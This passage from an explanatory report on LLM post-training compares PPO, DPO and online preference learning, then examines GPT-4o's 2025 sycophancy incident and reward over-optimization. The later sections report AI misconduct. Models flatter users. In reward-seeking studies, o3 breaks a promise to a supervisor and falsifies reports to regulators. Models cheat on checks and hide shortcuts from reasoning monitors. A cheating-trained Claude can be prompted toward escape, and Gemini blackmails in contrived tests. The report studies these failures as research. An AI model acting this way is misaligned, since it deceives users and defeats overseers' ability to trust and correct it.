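|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
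| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO did better than DPO on every dataset, but only by 0.7 points on average, while the best and worst datasets differed by more than 6 points with either method. On UltraFeedback, PPO gained 5.4 points over the SFT model, and DPO gained 4.2 without reinforcement learning. Most of the benefit therefore came from the preference data.

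The results differed by category. PPO led by 2.9 points in coding and 2.3 in safety but trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness. Neither method changed factual knowledge much.

PPO and DPO differ both in their algorithms and in where their answers come from. In a Google DeepMind study, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the same algorithm throughout, a relative of DPO with a squared loss, and changed only the answers. Offline training used pairs collected in advance, while online training used pairs that the current policy had just generated, with a preference model picking the winners. The preference model was trained on the same pairs as the offline policy, so it had no extra data.

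The team used a model with 11 billion parameters in place of human judges to make scoring consistent. It labeled the training pairs and determined the final win rates for the policies, which had 770 million parameters. Training longer with either method can move a policy further from the SFT model, so the team compared policies at equal KL divergence from it.

Online training generally won more comparisons at the same divergence on all four datasets, and its best results were higher, even though the team tried more settings for offline training. Both methods suffered from reward over-optimization, with win rates that rose and then fell. The team then tested several explanations for the gap:

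- **Wider coverage.** They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and used them for offline training. This helped little, except on one dataset.
- **Better answers.** Offline training on answers from the final online policies barely improved on the SFT model.
- **Better judgment.** The offline policies could identify the preferred answer in the original data 60% to 70% of the time, and the online policies less than half the time. Yet the online policies wrote better answers.
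- **Larger models.** The gap narrowed slowly as the policy grew to 11 billion parameters but didn't close.

Offline training worked best when at least one answer in each pair came from the SFT model, or from something close to it. Feedback on answers a model is likely to give seems more useful than feedback on better answers it would rarely produce. The models were far from state of the art even in 2024, and it may be easier to get good ratings from an artificial judge than from people.

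Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, repeated the comparison on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and varied how often the model generated new answers. They trained separate models for math, with an automatic check, and for ordinary user requests, with an existing reward model as the judge:

| Training | Math500 (competition math) | AlpacaEval (user requests) |
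|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 39.4% |
| DPO, model refreshed every 10 steps | 57.2% | 61.1% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 62.8% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 59.1% |

Switching from DPO to GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, made little difference. Replacing old answers with new ones mattered much more, especially on user requests. In math, generating new answers only every 100 steps was enough. Refreshing them less often is convenient because many machines can then generate answers in parallel while training continues.

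In the online and semi-online math training, the preferred answers didn't become much less likely. Lanchantin and colleagues say this is why adding an SFT term to the loss didn't help. But the judge for user requests favored longer answers, and the model's answers grew longer during training. The team used a length-adjusted score to choose among saved versions of the model, and AlpacaEval makes a similar adjustment.

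### Why a reward model can help without adding information

These results are puzzling because training through a reward model should do no better than training on the comparisons directly. By a theorem called the data processing inequality, processing data can lose information about its source but cannot add any. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the preference model was trained only on the same comparisons as the offline policy, and the policy's new answers contained no new human judgments.

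In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved that RLHF and DPO produce the same policy if the policy and the reward model can represent the same set of reward functions and training finds the exact optimum. They also showed that the two methods don't produce the same policy in practice.

They used DPO to train Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, both offline and online. They trained the reward model from the same SFT model as the policy, on the same comparisons. For the online version, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and the worst. GPT-4o preferred the online summaries to the offline ones by 10 to 12 percentage points. A round of online training also improved models already trained with offline DPO, without further human data.

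Their explanation is that judging an answer can be simpler than producing one. You can recognize a good route through a maze by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to find one you have to know which way to turn at every junction. A few comparisons of finished routes can teach the rule for judging them, but teaching the turns would take comparisons at every junction.

If neural networks find simple rules from less data than complicated ones, the reward model can learn a good rule from a limited set of comparisons. Reinforcement learning can then consider only policies that are best under some simple rule. DPO must search all policies, including many that fit the comparisons but follow no simple rule. Its implied reward has the same difficulty, because it is a sum over tokens, and the right probability for each token depends on everything that could come after it.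 On this account, the reward model helps training use the information in the comparisons without adding any of its own.

Several results support the explanation. The reward models predicted held-out comparisons better than policies trained on the same data. A reward model much smaller than the policy was almost as good at choosing the best of several summaries, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple. The team also enlarged the set of online examples by nearly tripling the number of prompts, but saw almost no improvement.

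In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove a related result for a simplified model. If the true reward depends on only k of d possible features, and there are n comparisons, DPO's error is at least proportional to d / n, while the reward model's error can be as low as about k × log d / n. With 10,000 features, of which 10 matter, the second figure is about a hundredth of the first, ignoring constants. They also show that DPO does at least as well as RLHF, and can do better, when the policy is flexible enough to represent the best behavior but the reward model is too limited to represent people's preferences, because the reward model's errors carry over to the policy that RLHF trains.

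Tang and colleagues' shuffled data is harder to explain this way. The preference model also chose the winners in those pairs, yet training offline on them helped little. The source of the answers may explain the difference. Swamy and colleagues' policy trained on its own recent summaries, whereas most of the shuffled pairs came from later versions of another policy. A simple judge may help only when it grades answers the model is likely to give.

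### When the detour should not help

If this explanation is right, online training should bring no gain when judging an output is as hard as producing one. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways.

In one experiment, researchers shortened the task by asking for two-word summaries. With so few words to choose, planning ahead hardly matters, and a model that can score every option can pick the best. Online training raised the win rate by only about 1 percentage point.

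They also made judging harder by ranking summaries with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words match a person's reference summary in the same order, instead of asking which summary was better. To judge by ROUGE-L, a model has to know what the reference summary contains, and a model that knows this can write the summary just as easily. Online training brought no improvement, even though there was room for it, since a second pass of offline DPO still raised the score slightly.

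The gap should also vanish with unlimited comparisons, because there would be enough data to learn the right choice at every point. In the summary experiments, though, the gap stayed about the same when the data grew to the full set of roughly 93,000 comparisons. Swamy and colleagues expect a larger gap in long tasks with many steps, but didn't test any. Their evidence comes from one kind of task and fairly small models, and they describe their explanation only as the one with the least evidence against it.

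### The choice for Google Cloud customers

Google Cloud offers businesses three ways to adapt Gemini models: SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. These services start from models that Google has already trained, so they don't show how Google uses the methods itself. The practical difference between them is the data a customer needs:

| Service | What the customer supplies | When Google recommends it |
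|---|---|---|
| SFT | Prompts with target answers | Before preference tuning |
| Preference tuning | Prompts with a preferred and a rejected answer | For subjective preferences that are hard to capture with labels or SFT alone |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts and a reward function | For reasoning, complex instructions and creative work, when the best approach isn't obvious from examples |

According to Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models*, preference tuning accepts text only, with up to 10 million examples. The page doesn't name the algorithm, but it describes training that widens the gap in likelihood between preferred and rejected answers, as DPO does. Google Cloud strongly recommends SFT on the preferred answers first, usually for one or two passes, and then preference tuning from the resulting model. Customers can build the SFT dataset by removing the rejected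 answers from their existing comparisons.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) reports results that support this order. The table shows how often each trained version of two chat models beat the original, leaving out ties:

| Training | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| DPO without SFT | 46.9% | 47.1% |
| DPO after SFT | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| Direct reward after SFT | 73.8% | 75.9% |

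DPO without SFT did no better than the original models. SFT produced nearly all the improvement on Qwen. Optimizing a reward directly worked much better than DPO on Gemma but worse on Qwen, so a customer can't assume that either method will work better on a particular model.

SFT on the preferred answers also makes them more likely before preference tuning begins. That brings the model closer to the data, which helped offline training in Tang and colleagues' experiments. Likelihood displacement can still happen, as it did in Razin and colleagues' models, which had also been trained with SFT on the preferred words.

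Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* describes an online process in which Gemini generates answers to the customer's prompts, a reward function scores them and the service updates the model. The reward can come from ordinary code, another language model or a custom function, and the prompts can include images, audio and video. The service supports only Gemini 3.5 Flash, and customers can run it after SFT or an earlier round of reinforcement learning.

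A company that has ideal replies to customer emails could use them for SFT. If it has only records of which of two drafts its staff chose, preference tuning fits better. Reinforcement learning suits tasks like writing database queries, where software can run each query and check the result. The company could also use reinforcement learning for emails, but it would first need a reward function that can score replies no employee has read.

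## GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025: when the reward misleads

A reward function can score an answer that nobody has read, but the score helps only if it reflects what the developer wants. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that it had trained with an added reward based on users' ratings. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

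Researchers call this fault sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as tailoring answers to the quirks of the people who judge them instead of improving the answers.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI published two accounts of the incident. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, is short and attributes the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains the training.

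OpenAI trains each major update with SFT on ideal answers written by people or existing models, followed by reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behavior. The weight of each signal affects what the model learns.

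The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and better use of feedback and of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. One change added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes favor agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the problem worse.

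A simplified example shows how much the weights can matter. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and the model is equally likely to criticize it honestly or to flatter the user. The main reward gives criticism 1.0 and flattery 0.4, while the thumbs reward gives criticism 0.2 and flattery 0.9. If the total reward is a weighted average of the two and β is 0.05, the formula for the RLHF optimum gives these results:

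| Weight on thumbs reward | Criticism's lead in total reward | Honest criticism | Flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.21 | 98.5% | 1.5% |
| 40% | +0.08 | 83% | 17% |
| 50% | −0.05 | 27% | 73% |
| 60% | −0.18 | 3% | 97% |

The rewards are the same in each row, but moving 20 points of weight makes flattery the usual answer. OpenAI hasn't published the weights it actually used. It calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no results for versions trained without one of the changes, so the thumbs data probably contributed but hasn't been shown to be the only cause.

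### How the update passed its tests

According to OpenAI, the new version validated users' doubts, fueled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, some of them for deeply personal advice.

OpenAI had run several kinds of checks before the launch:

| Check | What it covered | What it found about the update |
|---|---|---|
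| Automatic evaluations | Math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good results |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | No specific test for sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt to use | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |

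The user trial was a weak check on the new reward because both relied on thumbs ratings. If users give agreeable answers higher ratings, a more agreeable model earns a higher reward in training and then does better in the trial. The expert testers provided more independent evidence, but they weren't specifically checking for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI launched the update because of the user results and later called that decision wrong.

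The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Changing the prompt was quick because it required no training, but it left the learned behavior in the model's parameters. OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, to treat faults in behavior as grounds for blocking a launch even when user trials look good, and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

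### Why ratings can favor agreement

A person who asks a question often doesn't know the answer, so they can't easily tell a correct answer from one that agrees with their mistake. They may also enjoy hearing that they are right. When users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, they usually see only one answer and can't compare it with a more honest one.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gave early evidence that these preferences reach the reward model. The team found sycophancy in five chatbots. For example, Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of the questions when users expressed doubt about its answers. The team also found, in a published set of human comparisons, that labelers were more likely to choose an answer if it matched the user's views.

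When users believed a common misconception, the reward model used for Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with them above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. A correction with a full explanation did better, but on the hardest misconceptions the answer that agreed with the user still scored higher nearly half the time. People also sometimes chose the answer that agreed with the user over a correct one.

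The problem outlasted those models. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments on personal conflicts, flattering answers made participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. Yet participants rated these answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. A thumbs-up records this immediate approval but not the later effects on the user's relationships.

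### Flattery without rewards

Reinforcement learning isn't the only source of sycophancy. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez, Ringer and colleagues tested Anthropic models after different amounts of RLHF, including none. Larger models tended to repeat the user's opinion back, about as much without RLHF as with it. One likely reason is that pre-training text includes many online conversations between people who already agree.

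SFT can also make the problem worse or better. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) found that instruction tuning, a form of SFT, made Google's PaLM models more likely to follow a user's stated opinion. Further SFT on simple artificial examples, in which the truth of a claim didn't depend on the user's opinion, made them less likely to do so.

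Sharma and colleagues likewise found sycophancy in a model before its reinforcement learning began. Some forms of it, but not all, increased during that stage. If a base model sometimes flatters people, a reward biased toward flattery reinforces those answers during RLHF and makes them more common.

### Why scores rise while quality falls

Reward over-optimization could still occur even if raters always preferred good answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this happens. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of tests they needed, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. They kept this model fixed and called it the gold reward model.

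The team used the gold model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers and held back 10% of the comparisons for testing. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. Then they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy to get high scores from a proxy, and scored the same answers with the gold model. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell.

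The curves depend on how far the policy moves from its starting point. With d as the square root of KL(π ‖ π₀), the gold score after reinforcement learning closely follows

gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The starting policy has a gold score of zero. The constants a and b depend on the proxy, and a larger b makes the gold score fall earlier and more steeply. The gold score peaks where the slope of the curve is zero, at d = exp(a/b − 1), and its value there is b × d.

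For illustration, let a = 1 and b = 0.4. The peak is then at d = e^1.5 ≈ 4.48, which is a KL divergence of about 20, and the gold score there is 0.4 × 4.48 ≈ 1.79. Other points on the same curve show the rise and fall:

| KL from start | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 4.48 | 1.79 |
| 64 | 8 | 1.35 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0 |
| 196 | 14 | −0.78 |

At a KL divergence of 148, the gain from training is gone, and beyond that the policy is worse than when it started. For any a and b, the gain disappears at e² (about 7.4) times the KL divergence at the peak.

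Best-of-n sampling also leads to over-optimization, but it follows a different curve, d × (a − b × d). The team chose this formula using up to 1,000 drafts per prompt, then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. That makes the formula more convincing than one fitted to all the data afterward.

One of their sample questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 drafts to choose from, the proxy selected "A sponge". With 100, it selected a description of a tornado full of sharp debris. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Individual questions don't follow the average curve exactly. With 30,000 drafts, the proxy selected an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored higher than "A sponge".

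Gao and colleagues connect these results to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one when people target it. One cause is random error. If a proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and the two vary equally, then on average only half of any gain in the score reflects better quality. This kind of error exaggerates the improvement, but it can't by itself make quality fall.

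For the quality of answers to fall, the reward model must have learned a pattern that doesn't hold outside its training data. For instance, if longer answers are usually better in that data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers even when they are far too long. The same could happen with agreement. Confirming a user's correct statement is helpful, but a reward model that has learned this may also give high scores for agreeing with a delusion.

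Larger proxies and more comparisons improved the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. Repeating the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't help, but collecting 8,000 different ones did. A follow-up, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), therefore studies how far developers should let a policy move for a given number of comparisons.

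DPO and similar methods, which omit the reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score. Correcting for answer length didn't stop the over-optimization and may have made it worse.

GPT-4o's flattery only partly fits this account. Gao and colleagues measured the errors a proxy makes when imitating its judge, and say their experiment leaves out cases where the judge's ratings differ from what people really want. The users in OpenAI's trial appeared to like the new version, so a reward model that predicted their ratings perfectly could still have encouraged flattery, and more of the same ratings wouldn't have corrected it.

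### When a model follows what it believes about the grader

A model can learn to flatter people without any concept of reward. But it might also learn what its grader, the process that scores its answers, tends to reward, and act on that knowledge. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second case reward-seeking. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, looked for it in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a long run of reinforcement learning that included no safety training.

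Ordinary tests can't detect reward-seeking if the grader rewards the same behavior that the developers want. So the team made two copies of each model and fine-tuned each copy on a different set of invented documents, in which the grader rewarded something other than what the developers wanted. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Any difference between the two copies' behavior then showed how much the model's beliefs about the grader influenced it.

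In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then do a coding task that it could complete only with that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

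The late version was honest mainly when it believed honesty earned the reward. It also showed a large gap in a second test, in which it could falsify reports to regulators.

The team repeated the experiment with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. They trained 36 copies at each of four points in the run and tested them on 14 coding tasks. Copies from later in the run more often followed the grader's supposed style over those of users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The results changed much less when the documents set two of the other groups against each other, so the trend wasn't a general increase in obedience. The trend was weaker on some tasks, and the team doesn't know why.

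Reward-seeking could spread during reinforcement learning because working out what the grader rewards is useful in almost every task. o3's grader was automatic, so these results don't show that human feedback has the same effect. They do show that training with an accurate grader can have side effects. A model may produce correct code in training and still learn a strategy that leads to dishonesty when it believes something other than correct code will earn the reward.

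Training models to cheat made the effect stronger. On one choice of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favor was 33 percentage points for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a copy trained to cheat on tests. For the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, the gap was 2 points for the original and 15 for the copy trained to cheat.

In a study of Anthropic's Claude, Qi and colleagues (2026) found a limit to how far such habits spread. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that the team deliberately trained a version of Claude on the most faulty tasks they could find, and it learned to cheat. It still refused to help with terrorism or to escape onto the internet when requests had nothing to do with grading. But the team could get it to do such things when the prompt said its work would be graded and a grader was clearly visible.

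### A penalty on the wrong text

Developers can penalize cheating, but the result depends on what the penalty measures. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Dragan and Popa describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

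Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. During a small training run that was not part of any released model, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts grew proportionally, there were about 46 silent shortcuts at the end for every 11 at the start.

The penalty had evidently changed what the model wrote more than how it behaved. In a similar run where the penalty didn't depend on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This comparison supports Google's explanation and its policy of not using its reasoning monitors to set rewards. However, two small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a full-sized model.

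Recent tests show large differences in how often models cheat. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* describes a test in which Gray Swan, an AI security company, gave agents chances to pass a check without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 4.1% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* puts the rate for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all use reinforcement learning, so rewards don't inevitably produce frequent cheating.

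### What the defenses can and can't fix

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. It didn't let the policy reach a higher gold score at any given distance, although the team warns that this result may depend on their settings.

The penalty also does little to prevent unwanted behavior that is close to what the model already does. In the business-plan example, raising flattery from 50% of answers to 97% requires a KL divergence of only 0.57. Janiak and colleagues allowed PPO roughly ten times that divergence when trying to avoid false refusals.

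Fresh preference data works better against errors in the reward model. If developers divide training into k rounds and retrain the reward model before each one, Gao and colleagues' formula becomes

gold score = d × (a − b × log d + b × log k)

With the earlier values of a and b, one long round to d = 8 gives a gold score of 1.35, while four rounds of d = 2 give a total of 5.78. The four-round total is optimistic because it assumes that the distances add up and that a and b stay the same in every round. Gao and colleagues didn't test either assumption across rounds.

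New ratings help correct a fault only if the raters object to it. Raters would mark down a rambling paragraph about Paris, but many ChatGPT users might give a flattering answer another thumbs-up. To correct flattery, developers need different raters or a different question. They could ask experts whether an answer was right, or ask users a month later whether the advice had helped.

A written rubric can state that an answer shouldn't praise a bad plan, even if the user wants praise. Google uses a rubric this way with Gemini's critic. But the rule only works if it affects the reward or the decision to launch. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, but none of the tests required for a launch specifically measured it.

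Using several reward models helps if they make different mistakes, but OpenAI already used several reward signals, and adding another seems to have made GPT-4o worse. Counting only the lower of two scores wouldn't necessarily help either. In the business-plan example, criticism would get 0.2 (from the thumbs reward) and flattery would get 0.4 (from the main reward), so flattery would still score higher. Developers could instead reject any answer that falls below a minimum score for honesty, then use the other rewards to choose among the rest.

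Even with these methods, developers need a test that measures the fault directly and is not used in the reward. If they later train on that test's scores, they need a new one.

### The corresponding faults of examples

SFT has no reward model whose errors a policy can exploit. If the people writing demonstrations flatter the user in 20% of their answers to bad business plans, SFT moves the model toward that rate. A biased reward can raise the same model's rate to 97%, far above the rate in the demonstrations or in the raters' own behavior.

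SFT also teaches a model to copy the mistakes in its examples. It can even teach a broader fault than any single example contains, as when examples containing facts the model doesn't know encourage it to make things up. Developers using a reward can sometimes correct a fault by lowering the score for it, but those using examples have to find the bad ones and remove or rewrite them, or add enough good ones to outweigh them.

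Examples can also teach a model to please someone. To check their method, Højmark and colleagues instructed gpt-oss-120b to act on behalf of the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. They kept the answers that favored the chosen side, removed the instruction and rewrote the reasoning to present pleasing that side as the model's own goal. After SFT on these examples, the models generally favored the side they had learned to please. The exception was the model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly toward the grader in three of the four tests, possibly because gpt-oss-120b had already favored the grader.

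Developers can bring bias into SFT if they use a biased score to choose the examples. Zhou and colleagues picked Stack Exchange answers with many votes for LIMA, and votes reflect what readers like. DeepSeek kept only correct solutions for R1, and a program can check a solution's answer. If OpenAI had used SFT on the ChatGPT answers with the most thumbs-up ratings, the model would also have learned users' preference for agreement, but one round would have pulled it only toward the flattery already in those answers.

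## Gemini with the example stage alone: a 2026 experiment

In June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how the company's models work internally, trained two Gemini base models using only SFT. It then compared them with the released versions, which had also been through reinforcement learning. On most safety tests, each SFT-only model behaved much like its released version, which the team had not expected.

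*SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) is a short, informal Google DeepMind post by Josh Engels, Arthur Conmy and two colleagues. It shows how a model behaves without the reward stage, which the model cards for recent Gemini models do not show.

### Taking away the reward stage

The team started from the base versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and fine-tuned them on Gemini's own SFT data. It then ran several sets of tests:

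| Test | What the model had to do | What the team measured |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment dilemmas | Make a decision in a single-prompt scenario adapted from Petri, an automated auditing tool | Wrong decisions, and signs that the model knew it was in a test |
| Refusals | Answer harmful prompts and harmless ones that look harmful | Unsafe answers and needless refusals |
| Coding | Speed up an algorithm, timed by a script that the model can't edit | Cheating of any kind |
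| User prompts | Answer 50,000 random, anonymized prompts from free users of Google's AI Studio | Unwanted behavior in the reasoning or the answer |
| ODCV | Reach a goal under strong pressure to perform | Broken constraints |

The team found the results for the SFT-only and released models "remarkably similar". They conclude that pre-training and SFT together cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant behavior, which makes SFT a good place to try to improve it. The SFT-only models also cheated on the coding task about as often as the released ones, so this fault can develop without Gemini's reinforcement learning stage.

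The team warns against applying the result to other companies' models and notes that future Gemini versions may differ. Two models with similar totals can also behave differently. For example, each might refuse 5% of harmless prompts but refuse different ones.

Another weakness of the user prompts is that other models judged the answers, and many of the behaviors they flagged were probably false alarms. Suppose the judges wrongly flag 1% of answers, and a fault actually occurs in 0.1% of one model's answers and 0.2% of the other's. The measured rates would be about 1.1% and 1.2%. Even with 50,000 prompts, that difference would be within the margin of error, although one model has the fault twice as often.

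Readers of the post raised other doubts. One suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety may be weak, in which case the result would reflect how Gemini was trained, not the limits of what rewards can do. The same reader thought the audits might miss the properties that reinforcement learning changes. Others asked whether the team had used the same data and settings as in production, and how much of the behavior came from pre-training alone. The post compares only the SFT-only and released models, so it can't separate the effects of pre-training from those of SFT.

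### Three habits that survived filtering

If SFT causes a bad habit, developers should be able to remove it by deleting the examples that show it. The team found that this often works surprisingly poorly. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026), Google DeepMind examined three habits of Gemini 3 Flash after SFT:

- **Date confusion.** The model doubts that the year is really 2026. The team measured this with 800 requests to summarize documents dated 2026.
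- **Blackmail.** In a highly contrived test, the model can blackmail somebody. The team counted how often it did.
- **Distress.** The model expresses negative emotion when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong. Another model scored the intensity from 0 to 10.

A habit could come from pre-training, from the prompts used in SFT or from the answers to those prompts. To test these possibilities, the team used data from Olmo 3, the Allen Institute's open model, which didn't show the habits after its own SFT. The team chose 10,000 of Olmo's SFT prompts at random and trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on them four times, each time with answers from a different source. One set was Olmo's original answers, which came from the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote one of the other three sets.

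Blackmail and date confusion persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but not when the other models did. The base model and the prompts were the same each time, so the answers must have caused the difference. A student's score generally rose or fell with its teacher's, but the teachers showed more date confusion and less blackmail than their students.

Distress, by contrast, fell when the team switched from Gemini's prompts to Olmo's. With Olmo's prompts, the choice of teacher made little difference. Pre-training also seems to affect distress, because the Olmo base model showed much less of it than Gemini 3 Flash after training on the same Olmo data.

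Olmo's low blackmail score is weak evidence of good behavior, since the model almost never noticed that it could blackmail anyone. Gemini 3 Flash is a better test. After training on Olmo's original answers, it noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than after training on other teachers' answers. When it did notice, it used blackmail less often than after training on any other teacher's answers.

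The habit of doubting the date may not be unique to Gemini either. A reader of Google DeepMind's post ran a quick check on two of Google's open Gemma models and one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The Gemma models showed the habit, but not much more than Qwen did.

### Replacing answers and dropping prompts

The team next looked for the examples responsible. When it mixed Gemini's and Olmo's answers at random, date confusion rose steadily with the share of Gemini answers. Blackmail rose less steadily and seemed to require fewer Gemini answers.

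It then changed the answers only for certain kinds of prompt. For date confusion, the important group was the 734 prompts where either model's answer mentioned a date. For blackmail, it was the 540 where either answer involved role-play. The corresponding habit appeared when Gemini's answers were used for one of these groups and Olmo's for all other prompts, and it disappeared when the sources were reversed. Yet dropping the same prompts from the training data had almost no effect.

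A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the model's behavior on date questions depends on a weighted share of its training answers, and that an answer in the date group counts 100 times as much as any other. The 734 date answers then have a total weight of 734, and the other 9,266 have a total weight of about 93:

| Answers in the date group | All other answers | Gemini's weighted share | Date confusion in the experiment |
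|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Gemini's | 100% | Yes |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | 11% | No |
| Dropped | Gemini's | 100% | Yes |
| Gemini's | Olmo's | 89% | Yes |
| Dropped | Olmo's | 0% | No |

Dropping the date group removes the strongest evidence for the habit, but the remaining examples still come from Gemini and provide weak evidence for it. Replacing the answers adds evidence against the habit. A developer who wants to remove a habit therefore needs to replace the bad answers with good ones, either from a teacher without the habit or written by hand.

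The team thinks Gemini's readiness to play a role explains the blackmail, because a model that learns to role-play will also act out the contrived scenario. Many other groups of answers also affected how often the model resorted to blackmail. In one run, the team used Gemini's answers for only 89 prompts, less than 1% of the examples, and blackmail still increased. These prompts all came from a safety dataset called WildGuardMix, and at least one of the two models had refused each of them.

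### Which explanations remain

The team had begun with seven possible reasons why filtering fails. The experiments bear on them as follows:

| Explanation | After the experiments |
|---|---|
| Mild examples of the habit slip past the filter, and the model learns the stronger form from them | Still possible |
| The remaining examples fit an assistant with the habit, so the model learns to act like one | Still possible |
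| SFT identifies the model as Gemini, and it takes on whatever pre-training text associated with that name | Unlikely in a simple form, because the three habits behaved differently |
| "Subliminal learning" passes on the teacher's traits through unrelated text, if teacher and student started from the same parameters | Unlikely, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash started from different ones |
| The prompts don't cover the situation, so the model falls back on pre-training | Ruled out for dates and blackmail, possible for distress |
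| The prompts encourage the habit whoever answers them | Ruled out for dates and blackmail, possible for distress |
| Pre-training fixes the habit, and no SFT data can change it | Ruled out for dates and blackmail |

The evidence against subliminal learning applies only to its original, narrow form. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which a teacher that had a trait only because of its prompt passed the trait to students from other model families, even though the text was filtered by meaning. The paper itself finds that a bias can pass from a fine-tuned teacher to a student in another family, and concludes that developers can't make agent training data safe just by removing the harmful actions.

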